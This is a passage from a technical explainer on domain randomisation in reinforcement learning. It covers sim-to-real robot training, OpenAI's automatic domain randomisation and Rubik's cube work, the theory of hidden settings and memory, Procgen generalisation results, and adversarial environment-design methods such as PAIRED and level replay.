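| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |

With no randomisation, the robot moves as fast as the guessed limit allows, and it drops every cup if the real limit is slightly lower. As the range widens, the robot slows down, which makes it safer, but by w = 0.33 it has lost a third of its speed. This is the cautious policy that practitioners worry about. Beyond w = 0.33 the best policy speeds up again, because going slowly enough for the slipperiest cups would sacrifice too much speed on all the others. At w = 0.5 the robot drops a quarter of the cups it meets in training,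 even though all of them are inside the support. A robot that could test its grip before setting off would do better, as the next section explains.

Wide ranges also slow down learning. In 2019 OpenAI trained policies from scratch to turn a block, with the ranges fixed at one of four widths, and tested them in simulation. Training took longer with wider ranges. OpenAI suspected that training would fail altogether if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, because an untrained policy would almost never succeed and so would get no useful reward.

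Ranges that are too narrow cause a different failure, which may not appear until the policy is on the robot. In 2019 OpenAI reran the policy that had achieved a median of 13 rotations the year before, and the median fell to 2. The policy was the same, but the team had since modified the hand, with different cabling and more rubber on the fingertips, and had changed other parts of the set-up. The team then trained a new policy with the 2018 ranges on its current system. This policy averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation, but its median on the real hand was 1.

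The 2018 ranges therefore suited one robot in one particular state. OpenAI acknowledged that in 2018 it had tuned the simulation and the ranges by hand to match the hardware, and that this time it had not. This weakens the 2018 result as evidence for the coverage premise, because repeated tests on the real robot helped to choose the ranges.

### Choosing ranges with a little real data

The traditional way to choose randomisation ranges is to calibrate the simulator, guess the ranges, train a policy, try it on the robot and adjust, which is slow. Leibovich and colleagues needed 60 to 75 minutes of robot time to evaluate one policy for picking up a small cube. They trained 60 policies, three for each of 20 ways of randomising the images, and spent more than 130 hours testing them on the real arm. The average success rate was about 31 per cent.

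The team then looked for a way to rank policies without running them in the real world. If coverage holds, the network should react to real pictures much as it does to simulated ones. So they recorded the network's internal activity during training, fitted a statistical model to it, and calculated the probability, under that model, of the activity produced by a few dozen real photographs. They put this probability on the same scale as the policy's score on simulated settings held back from training, then multiplied the two. The combined score ranked policies better than either number alone. It works like an easy test of coverage, but only for what the camera sees, because photographs can't show whether the simulated friction is wrong.

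If engineers can run policies on the real system, they can use the results directly. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write the choice of ranges as one optimisation inside another. Let φ stand for the numbers that describe the training distribution, such as the centre and spread of each setting. The inner problem is ordinary domain randomisation:

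π*(φ) = the policy with the highest average return when ξ is drawn from p_φ.

The outer problem is to choose φ so that π*(φ) scores as well as possible in the real world. PPO solves the inner problem. The team used a simple search for the outer one, which tries several values of φ, keeps the best and then tries new values near those.

The test used a second simulator in place of the real world. Policies for two simulated walking machines learned in one physics program and had to work in another, with 9 settings to randomise for one machine and 15 for the other. Optimising the starting ranges raised scores by an average of 102 per cent for the first machine and 80 per cent for the second. The smallest improvements over five repetitions were 28 and 19 per cent. The starting ranges were a fairly weak baseline, since they gave every setting a variance of 1 regardless of its scale. Each trial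 value of φ also requires a complete training run followed by tests on the target. Still, the learning rule was the same throughout, so the gains came from changing the distribution alone.

This result only partly supports the argument that robust agents need no new algorithm. It confirms that the training distribution matters a great deal and that improving it can replace improving the algorithm. But the improvement came from feedback from the target, which the five steps at the start of this section don't include.

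### Automatic ranges and the Rubik's cube

OpenAI's 2019 solution was to let the ranges grow during training. Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) starts with a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real robot, in which every setting's lower and upper limits are equal. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Pick one setting at random and fix it at its current lower or upper limit. Draw all the others from their current ranges.
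2. Run the policy in that environment and record how well it does.
3. Once there are enough results for that limit, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed amount. If it is below a low threshold, move it back inwards.

Most episodes draw every setting from its current range, and PPO trains on them. The policy always practises on tasks it can nearly do, which avoids ranges so wide that learning never starts. In the experiment with fixed widths, ADR reached a good score in simulation much sooner than any fixed range did.

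ADR widens a setting's range when the policy performs well at its limit, and it uses no information about the real world beyond the starting values. Widening the ranges as far as the policy can handle makes them more likely to cover real conditions. People still have to choose which settings to randomise, so ADR would never have added the screw holes. It also tests only one setting at its limit at a time, so a policy could pass every test and still fail when several settings are extreme together.

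OpenAI compared ADR with its hand-picked 2018 ranges on the block, training both for just under 14 days with the same network and computing power. In simulation the two policies did about equally well, averaging 40.5 successes with ADR and 42.5 with the hand-picked ranges. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the ADR policy had a median of 11.5 successes and the other policy had a median of 1. By OpenAI's measure, the average logarithm of the ranges, the ADR ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide. This comparison is probably the cleanest evidence for the coverage premise in OpenAI's work, because only the training distribution differed. Longer and larger ADR runs did better still, up to a median of 42, but they had more computing power as well as wider ranges, so it isn't clear which helped.

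The Rubik's cube was a harder test. The simulated cube had 26 pieces, and the team calibrated it only roughly, leaving the rest to ADR. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it in a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, which made 43 steps. Scrambling the cube this way is as hard as solving it from the scrambled state. Each policy had ten trials.

| Ranges and training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
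|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, several months, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy as in the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The success rates look low partly because a trial succeeds only if every step does. A hand that completed each step 96 per cent of the time would finish all 43 in about 17 per cent of trials. The sequence was also close to the worst case, since almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 quarter turns. The 20 per cent figure comes from two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent.

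On the cube, ADR did only slightly better than hand-picked ranges after equal training, 3.8 steps against 1.8. The large gains came from policies that trained for months, and the team also changed the network, the simulation and other training settings during that time. The cube project, though much better known, is therefore weaker evidence for wider ranges than the block experiment is.

Its title, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, is also easy to misread, because the neural network only carried out the moves. An existing program, the Kociemba solver, calculated them. OpenAI says so in the paper and explains that it was studying sensing and control, since software could already find the solution. That is a fair answer for robotics research. The sensors are a more serious qualification. The best results used a modified cube with electronics that reported the angle of each face, and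 no trial with cameras alone completed the sequence. The camera trials also used a slightly modified cube, with a corner cut out of each centre sticker so that the vision network could tell which way a face had turned.

The hand did show some robustness to conditions it had not been trained on. The team put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. It still managed several turns and flips in each case. But OpenAI did not count successes in these tests, so they show that the policy sometimes works outside its training distribution, but not how often.

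### A 2026 result that uses imitation

The robot-hand and cube projects each used one robot, in one laboratory, with one object at a time. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, tests coverage on a much larger scale. It describes MolmoBot, a robot policy that learned to pick up and place objects with no data from any real robot.

MolmoBot learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. The team wrote planning programs that carry out each task in simulation, computing a grasp, checking that the arm can reach it and trying again after a failure. The policy learned to imitate 1.7 million demonstrations recorded from these programs. The team describes the smallest of its policies as suitable for later improvement by reinforcement learning, but the published results come from imitation alone. They are therefore relevant to the first premise, coverage, but do not show whether PPO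 would have found an equally good policy.

The team used more than 200,000 simulated indoor scenes and, as is usual in domain randomisation, varied the lighting, surface textures, friction, joint damping, camera positions and starting positions. It also added noise to the planner's actions so that the demonstrations included recoveries from small errors.

The team tested the policies on a real arm in four settings at two institutions, with 120 trials per policy. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2 per cent of its trials. The strongest competitor, π0.5, succeeded in 39.2 per cent, although it had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-robot data. Part of the difference may come from the network's design, so the team also trained a network identical to that of an older competitor, π0, on its simulated data. This version succeeded in 46.5 per cent of trials and clearly beat the original π0, which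 had learned from real robots. For picking and placing solid objects on a table, then, training on varied simulations can work better than training on a large collection of real recordings.

For MolmoBot, "no real data" means no data from real robots. Its network started from a model already trained on a huge number of images and texts, which gave it broad exposure to the real world that OpenAI's networks in 2018 lacked. The team froze the part that processes images so that it would not adapt to the look of the simulator.

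That may explain a surprising result from smaller experiments, in which the team varied one ingredient at a time and tested each policy in 30 real attempts at picking up objects. Performance improved steadily as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Going from 10 to 100 object types helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot. Adding simulated environments made little difference in either. The team suggests that the pretrained image network already supplied much of the visual variety, and that variety in shapes and contacts mattered more. The results are noisy with only 30 attempts per policy, but they suggest that more variety is not always useful, and that its value depends on what the network has already learned.

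Coverage was much poorer for a harder task. A version of MolmoBot trained only to open doors, using a larger mobile robot, opened 77.7 per cent of them in simulation. In nine trials on three real doors, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults interfered with some trials, so the real rate is uncertain, but a policy that worked nearly as well on real doors as in simulation would rarely do so badly. The project excluded objects that bend and tasks that depend on sustained, delicate contact, because its simulator could not reproduce them accurately enough to generate demonstrations.

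## Training one policy to handle many different worlds

The second premise is that ordinary training produces one network that acts well in every world the simulator can generate.

### Hidden settings and memory

In the simplest kind of reinforcement-learning problem, called a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state contains everything relevant to choosing the next action, so the best policy needs no memory. For example, if the agent can observe a puck's position and velocity and the table never changes, it doesn't need to know how the puck got there.

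Randomising friction turns the task into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), because the full state now includes the friction, which the agent cannot see. Two pucks in the same place, pushed with the same force, can slide different distances, and the agent cannot tell why from a single observation.

The agent can recover some of the missing information from what happens after it acts. Let b(ξ) be the probability it should give to setting ξ. After action a in state s leads to state s′, Bayes' rule gives

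new b(ξ) ∝ b(ξ) × P_ξ(s′ given s, a),

where P_ξ is the probability of that outcome under ξ. If a gentle push sends the puck far on 80 per cent of tries on a slippery table and 20 per cent on a sticky one, then one long slide moves the probability of "slippery" from 50 to 80 per cent. Three in a row move it to 98.5 per cent.

PPO does not perform this calculation. Engineers give the network a memory, a set of numbers it updates at every step, as OpenAI did for the robot hand. Training makes those numbers reflect friction only because a policy that responds to friction scores higher.

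A hypothetical example shows how much memory can help. A robot pushes objects across a floor that is equally likely to be slippery or sticky, and the right technique for the floor earns 1 point per step. A policy without memory has to use the same technique on both floors, and the best compromise earns 0.6 points per step. A policy with memory earns 0.5 points per step for the first 5 steps, while it finds out which floor it is on, and 1 point per step after that.

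| Steps in the episode | Compromise without memory | Policy with memory | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 60 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 997.5 | 1,000 |

The compromise policy is ahead of the policy with memory for the first six steps. After that, its loss keeps growing, reaching 40 points after 100 steps and 400 after 1,000, while the policy with memory never loses more than 2.5 points.

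Memory helps only if the agent can learn about its current world without ruining the attempt. The cup-carrying robot in the previous section had only one try, and with a half-width of 0.5 its best policy averaged 0.56. If it could first nudge each cup to find the limit, it could carry every cup just below that limit and average almost 1.00, minus any reward lost by nudging. It can learn to do this only in a simulator that allows nudging and in which cups respond to a nudge as real ones do.

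Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by feeding ξ to the network as an extra input. The state is then complete again, and a feed-forward network, which has no memory, can in principle match the specialist in every world. On the two floors it would earn the full 100 points in 100 steps. The simulated drivers of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, which a later section describes, run on a feed-forward network. Adding ξ as an input suits quantities that engineers can measure beforehand, such as the length of a vehicle. It is much less useful for a robot hand, since nobody knows the friction of the next object it will pick up. A wrong input can also do harm, because a memoryless robot given "slippery" on a sticky floor would use the wrong technique for the whole episode and could do worse than the compromise.

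### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved the previous section's bounds for settings that stay hidden. They model the simulator as a set of M decision processes that share states, actions and rewards but respond differently to the same action.

Their proofs only need there to be some policy with memory that comes within C points of the specialist in each of the M worlds. Nobody has to train it. If it exists, the policy with the highest average score has an average regret of at most C. Regret is never negative, so even if all of it falls in one world, the gap there is at most M × C. In the example with two floors, M = 2 and the exploring policy has C = 2.5, so the policy with the highest average score is at most 5 points behind the specialist on either floor. The earlier bound on failures under a rare condition, (1 − J)/q, comes from the same arithmetic.

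The size of C depends on how easily the agent can tell the worlds apart. Chen and colleagues call a set of worlds separated if every pair has a state and an action for which the next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least some fixed δ. Their exploring policy visits those states, tries those actions, and eliminates the worlds that fit the results badly. It then acts as the specialist for the remaining world.

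In the floor example, the loss from finding out which world the agent was in was a constant 2.5. In the theory, this loss grows slowly with the episode length H, because a mistaken identification spoils more steps in a longer episode, which justifies more checking. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* tightens Chen and colleagues' bound from (log H)³ to log H by recalculating how many trials the check needs. For an episode of 1,000 steps, log H is about 7 and its cube is about 330. Both bounds are also proportional to 1/δ⁴, so they become 16 times larger when the worlds are half as distinct.

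If some worlds are nearly identical, the √H bound applies instead, and a rough calculation explains the square root. Suppose the agent loses Δ reward per step when it chooses the wrong action for the world. It needs about 1/Δ² steps to tell two worlds apart, so it loses about 1/Δ in total. If it never tells them apart in an episode of H steps, it loses ΔH. The two losses are equal when Δ = 1/√H, and the loss is then about √H. In an episode of 10,000 steps, the worst difference is therefore about 0.01 per step, and the agent loses about 100 points. The loss is lower for smaller differences because each wrong action matters less, and for larger ones because the agent detects them sooner.

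Chen and colleagues also prove that memory can't eliminate the loss caused by uncertainty. For any policy, even one with memory, there is a set of M worlds in which it loses at least a constant times √(DMH), where D bounds the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. They add that without memory, the worst-case loss stays proportional to H.

These results describe how the loss grows, and for realistic simulators they allow very large losses. The upper bound without separation is proportional to D√(M³H log(MH)). Ten settings that are each either high or low give 1,024 worlds, so M³ is about a billion. Ignoring D, the logarithm and the constants, the bound exceeds the episode length H, which is also the greatest possible loss, until episodes last about a billion steps. By the same rough calculation, the lower bound falls below H at about a thousand steps. The episode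 length actually required could be anywhere between the two, so the theory gives a reason why domain randomisation can work but is of little use for predicting whether a particular robot will work.

For continuous settings such as friction, the probability that training draws a world close to the real one replaces 1/M. The permitted loss is inversely proportional to that probability. If ten settings are drawn uniformly and independently, doubling the width of every range makes a draw near the real world about 1,000 times rarer. Wider ranges therefore weaken the guarantee, even though they make it more likely to apply.

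Recorded data from the real machine can raise that probability. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses a method that fits a bell-shaped distribution over simulator settings, choosing the one that makes the recorded movements most likely, and then draws training settings from it. With enough recordings, the distribution puts more than half its weight within any chosen distance of the true settings. The proof assumes that some settings make the simulator match reality, and that the recordings include situations where the settings make a difference. If a robot arm never touches anything, for example, its recordings contain no information about surface friction, and the fitted distribution could settle on any settings that explain the recordings equally well. In the ideal case the spread shrinks to zero, which leaves a well-calibrated simulator with no randomisation.

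The amount of data this takes is clearer for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control signal. The standard task for these systems, linear quadratic control, is to keep a quadratic cost low. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a suitable sampling distribution, randomisation reduces the excess cost at the best possible rate as data accumulate. The usual method, which treats the best estimate of the system as exact, achieves the same rate. When data are scarce, robust control, which guards against the worst plausible system, does better because it can stabilise a system known only roughly.

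*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) addresses Chen and colleagues' assumption that training finds the policy with the highest average, but only for linear systems and a single controller without memory. Its procedure keeps the controlled systems stable and lowers the average cost at every iteration. Under a further condition on the cost, the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time. The paper leaves nonlinear systems, which include robot hands and anything that runs on a neural network, to future work. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) also notes a difficulty for these systems. As far as its researchers know, every bound on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation requires at least a finite list of actions, whereas robot motors usually accept any value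 within a range.

### Too few examples

Chen and colleagues allow unlimited sampling of every world in the set during training. But agents often train on a limited sample of levels, and Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that this creates hidden information even when the screen shows everything.

They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that always marks the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. During training the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reading maps scores higher. If it misreads the maps of new zoos more than 5 per cent of the time, looking through windows is the better strategy there, although it was not the best in any training zoo.

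Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as a problem in which each test episode draws one of the environments consistent with the training experience, and the agent cannot see which. They call this problem the epistemic POMDP, and prove that a policy's expected score in it equals its expected score on new levels, provided that the candidate environments are given the right probabilities. The best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory generally chooses its actions partly at random.

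One test of this idea was a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture from a standard set of clothing images and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to make one fixed guess per picture, so on unfamiliar pictures it either succeeded at once or repeated the same mistake for the rest of the episode. Two modified agents did as well as the standard one in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

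Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has an 80 per cent chance of being a shirt and a 20 per cent chance of being a coat. Over 20 guesses, always choosing "shirt" loses 4 points on average, while trying "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the best policy without memory picks each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. In this example, it chooses "shirt" two times in three and loses about 0.8 points on average.

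The result from Ghosh and colleagues is a direct objection to the second premise. They construct cases where a policy trained to maximise average reward over a fixed set of levels does arbitrarily badly on new ones. Adding an entropy bonus, a common extra term in PPO's objective that rewards randomness, is not enough in general, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation.

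Their remedy, LEEP, trains four policies with PPO on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy favours any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the game Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained network, and LEEP avoided this.

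LEEP changes the learning rule, so it counts as a new algorithm. A defender of the argument can reply that a simulator can generate as many levels as anyone wants, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that the robot would learn to read any map if it trained in enough zoos. The disagreement is then about how many levels are enough.

### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* measured this in CoinRun. The team trained every agent with PPO for 256 million steps, either on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, from which an agent saw about 2 million different levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a small image-processing network and a deeper one called IMPALA.

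| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks nearly perfected those levels but solved only two-thirds of the new ones. Training on more levels closed this gap without any change to PPO, as the argument predicts. The network also made a large difference. IMPALA trained on 2,000 levels did about as well on new levels as the small network trained on an unlimited supply, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on the network as well as the game.

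The team repeated the test on randomly generated mazes. The agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, so it needed memory to search well. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92.1 per cent of those and 68.1 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 mazes the figures were 99.2 and 87.5 per cent, and it took 128,000 to close the gap between training and new mazes. The mazes differ from CoinRun in other ways, but the team suggested that having to store and recall past experience makes generalisation harder. This complicates the second premise, because the memory that lets a policy infer hidden settings may also require many more training worlds.

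Adding training levels sometimes raised scores on those levels too. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins scattered over platforms, the average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, fell to 10.4 with 1,600 and rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. In supervised learning, training scores usually fall as the training set grows. The team attributed the rise to an accidental curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels helped on others.

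Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the 16 Procgen games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and trained PPO on them for 200 million steps, using sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels beyond some threshold also improved training scores. When the researchers instead trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, the agents became competent at the first several, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

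Testing every size of training set takes a lot of computation, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended a standard test with 500 levels, or 200 for the easier versions of the games. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalisation begins to appear. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes PPO as leaving significant generalisation gaps in all 16 games under this protocol. This is consistent with the finding that PPO can generalise from 10,000 levels, because the protocol tests learning from far fewer. Procgen can therefore support both research on better algorithms, which fixes the number of levels, and research on training with more levels, which fixes the algorithm.

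The CoinRun team also tried to close the gap without adding levels. With 500 training levels, standard techniques such as penalising large network weights and masking parts of the image with randomly coloured blocks improved scores on new levels, but making the agent act more randomly helped more than any of them. Ghosh and colleagues consider such results consistent with their theory, because an agent without memory that misreads a level can escape its mistake by chance.

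The number of training levels is also only a useful measure if new levels vary in the way that matters. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on far more CoinRun levels than the larger network needed to generalise, but the agents ignored the coin once it was moved.

### Interference between worlds

Even with unlimited worlds, one network may struggle to learn from all of them together. PPO computes each update to the network by averaging over a batch of experience. If the heavy robots in a batch need more force and the light ones need less, their contributions to the update largely cancel. The remainder depends on which worlds happened to be in the batch, so the updates become noisy.

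Zhao and Hospedales (2021), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, randomised wind, gravity, friction, body mass and starting position for simulated walking and running machines. They controlled all the ranges with one number between 0 and 1, the width. At the maximum width, gravity varied by 25 per cent either way, friction by 30 per cent and mass by 50 per cent. They trained PPO on two of the machines at different widths and tested it at a width of 0.5.

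As the training range widened, PPO's score in training fell steadily. Its score on the test conditions rose at first, because the wider range covered more of those conditions, then dropped rapidly once the width passed about 0.5. Past that width, PPO was also training on worlds more extreme than any in the test, which may explain some of the drop.

Zhao and Hospedales' remedy uses two agents. In each round, both draw a world at random and learn from their own experience with PPO. Each is also penalised when its action probabilities differ from the other's in the same state, so the two share what they have learned. This is a form of distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. With this method, the test score stayed stable up to much wider ranges of randomisation, and the updates were less noisy on the two machines where the researchers measured this.

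Part of the fall in PPO's training score probably came from missing information rather than noise. The policies had no memory and saw only the current state, so they had to compromise between light and heavy bodies. The paired agents' training scores also fell as the range widened, as one would expect if much of the loss came from missing information. The experiment cannot separate the two causes because it included no policy that had memory or received its own mass and friction as inputs.

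The distillation penalty changes the learning rule, and Zhao and Hospedales could not get the same benefit by simpler means. They tried PPO with batches of up to 16,384 steps, and it did best on the test conditions with 4,096. On one machine they tried 11 strengths of entropy bonus, and none matched the paired agents. They did not try networks larger than their two layers of 64 units, which is tiny. In Procgen, larger networks learned faster and generalised better, while the smallest almost completely failed to train. Someone who believes scale is enough could therefore blame the interference on small networks without memory, but would need to rerun the experiment with large ones to check.

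## Random sampling compared with environments chosen by an adversary

Domain randomisation draws environments from the same distribution throughout training, however good the agent becomes. The main objection is that it seldom produces hard cases. Blocks scattered at random over a grid almost always leave an open room with some clutter and hardly ever form a maze. Every maze can occur, but so rarely that the agent gets very little practice at mazes.

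Engineers can give hard cases more weight, but an example adapted from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* shows that this is not always enough. Suppose there are five environments, and a steady policy scores 75 in each of them. Five risky policies score 100 in four environments and 0 in the other, and each fails in a different one. With equal weights the risky policies average 80, so ordinary training prefers them to the steady one. Changing the weights doesn't help. In every environment the five risky policies score 80 on average between them, so under any weights at least one of them averages 80 or more. Maximum regret favours the steady policy, at 25 points against 100 for each risky one. (The example leaves out policies that pick one of the risky five at random, which would average 80 everywhere.)

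Some methods replace sampling from a fixed distribution with a program that chooses environments based on what the agent can and cannot yet do. Engineers still supply the simulator and decide which settings may vary. Since 2020, researchers have called most of these methods unsupervised environment design.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, observed that an error in a simulator affects a robot much as an extra force would. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the movement. So they kept friction and mass fixed and trained a second network, the adversary, to push the simulated robot at particular points on its body. Training alternates between the robot's network and the adversary.

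1. Freeze the adversary and train the robot's policy for some rounds.
2. Freeze the policy and train the adversary, whose reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed.

Both networks learned with Trust Region Policy Optimization, the predecessor of PPO. OpenAI pushed its simulated block in random directions, whereas this adversary learned when a push would do the most harm. When a cart balancing a pole was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more.

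The team trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without it on each of five simulated machines. In tests with no disturbance, the best policy trained with the adversary scored 5,444 on a running machine and 5,854 on a two-legged walker, while the best policy trained without it scored 5,093 and 5,418. On the other three machines the best policies were about equal. The difference was clearer when the mass or friction changed at test time. The ordinary policies lost much of their score, and the policies trained with the adversary did better for most combinations of mass and friction. Training against learned pushes can therefore prepare a policy for some changes in physics that it never met in training. But the ordinary policies had trained with only one mass and one friction, so the experiment does not show whether an adversary works better than domain randomisation.

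Engineers also have to limit the adversary's strength. A stronger adversary makes the policy practise on worse outcomes, but one that is too strong can always stop the robot from doing its task.

### Unsolvable levels

An adversary that earns reward whenever the agent fails can make the task impossible, for example by walling off the goal in a maze. The agent then scores the same whatever it does, so PPO has no better action to reinforce.

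*Emergent Complexity* trained a simulated one-legged hopper against an adversary that could twist its joints, and raised the adversary's strength over 300 rounds of training from a tenth of the hopper's own to the full amount. The hopper's reward then fell to zero and stayed there.

Regret avoids the problem because every policy has zero regret on a level that no policy can solve. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates the best achievable score by training a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels as the protagonist, which is the agent the engineers want. Each round has four steps.

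1. The adversary, also a network, builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. Both agents play several episodes of that level.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. PPO trains the protagonist to make this number smaller, and the antagonist and the adversary to make it larger.

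The adversary gets no reward from a level that neither agent can solve, and almost none from one that both solve easily. Its reward is highest when the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. If the agents score higher for finishing sooner, the antagonist might score 0.9 on a short level and 0.5 on a long one. The adversary then does best by building the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, and it has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

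The team compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with an adversary that simply minimised the agent's score. It trained five agents with each method, all using PPO, and gave each agent ten attempts at human-designed mazes. The table shows the success rates on two of the hardest mazes.

| Test level | Domain randomisation | Score-minimising adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
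| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Agents trained with domain randomisation did well on the easiest tests, which only changed the number of scattered blocks. PAIRED agents outperformed them in long, structured mazes that random sampling would almost never produce, but still failed there most of the time.

### The minimax-regret guarantee

PAIRED has a theoretical guarantee, which domain randomisation lacks, that the protagonist will have the lowest maximum regret of any policy (minimax regret). The guarantee holds if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no network can increase its own reward by changing alone, and if the adversary and antagonist together are the best possible response to the protagonist.

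A second theorem gives the practical consequence for tasks whose outcomes divide clearly into successes and failures, with a bigger gap between the two groups than within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax-regret policy does so too.

The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and networks that train against one another may never reach it. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the theory does not show that they will.

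In a car-racing experiment, PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation. Each method was trained for 5 million steps and tested on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, with ten runs per method. PAIRED's adversary had found tracks that suited the antagonist's strengths, and these became simpler as training went on. The protagonist drove badly even on simple tracks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED can match the best rival methods if its networks get a bonus for acting more randomly and its two agents also learn by imitation.

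### Replaying random levels

Prioritized Level Replay, introduced in 2021, generates levels at random, as domain randomisation does, instead of using a network to build them. It stores the levels on which the agent still seems to have much to learn.

1. With a set probability, draw a new level at random. Otherwise pick a stored level, favouring those with high scores.
2. Play the level and update the policy.
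3. Score the level by how wrong the critic's predictions of future reward were.
4. Keep the level if its score is among the highest so far.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the score with an estimate of regret and stopped updating the policy on new random levels, which the agent now played only for scoring. They derived the change in policy updates from a theorem. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, and let r be the share of training on replayed levels. At equilibrium, the policy's maximum regret is at most 2B(1 − r) above the lowest possible. If half the training is on replayed levels, this margin equals B, so the theorem guarantees nothing. At 95 per cent the margin is a tenth of B, and it is zero only when the agent learns from replayed levels alone.

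After 250 million steps in mazes, this robust version did significantly better across ten runs than domain randomisation with the same number of policy updates, and better than PAIRED had after 3 billion steps. In car racing it beat domain randomisation and the original version of level replay, although it learned from only half the experience it collected. Domain randomisation did moderately well there, partly because the car earned reward all the way round the track.

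Random generation with a good filter did better than a network trained to build levels, which weakens the case for an intelligent adversary. A later method, ACCEL, makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the new versions that score highly.

### Whether these methods beat random sampling

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) weakened the case for these methods by introducing a more realistic test, in which simulated robots find their way around obstacles using laser distance readings. When four robots had to navigate at once, level replay and ACCEL did not beat domain randomisation.

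The researchers blamed the estimates of regret, most of which rely on the critic, which is often wrong when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always solved, and compared each level's score with the agent's success rate. One common estimate rose slightly with the success rate, and the other often gave high scores to levels that the agent had already mastered. As a result, the stored levels were too easy, and agents succeeded in 84 to 97 per cent of their attempts at them, averaged over training.

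The team proposed a simpler score, which it called learnability. If s is the agent's success rate on a level, the score is

s × (1 − s).

Learnability is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, 0.09 for those it solves nine times in ten, and 0.25, the maximum, for those it solves half the time. The levels stored by the older methods averaged 0.01 to 0.02. The new method is called Sampling For Learnability (SFL).

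1. Draw thousands of random levels and let the current policy play them without learning.
2. Keep the levels with the highest learnability.
3. Train on them with PPO, in some tasks alongside new random levels.
4. After a set number of updates, start again.

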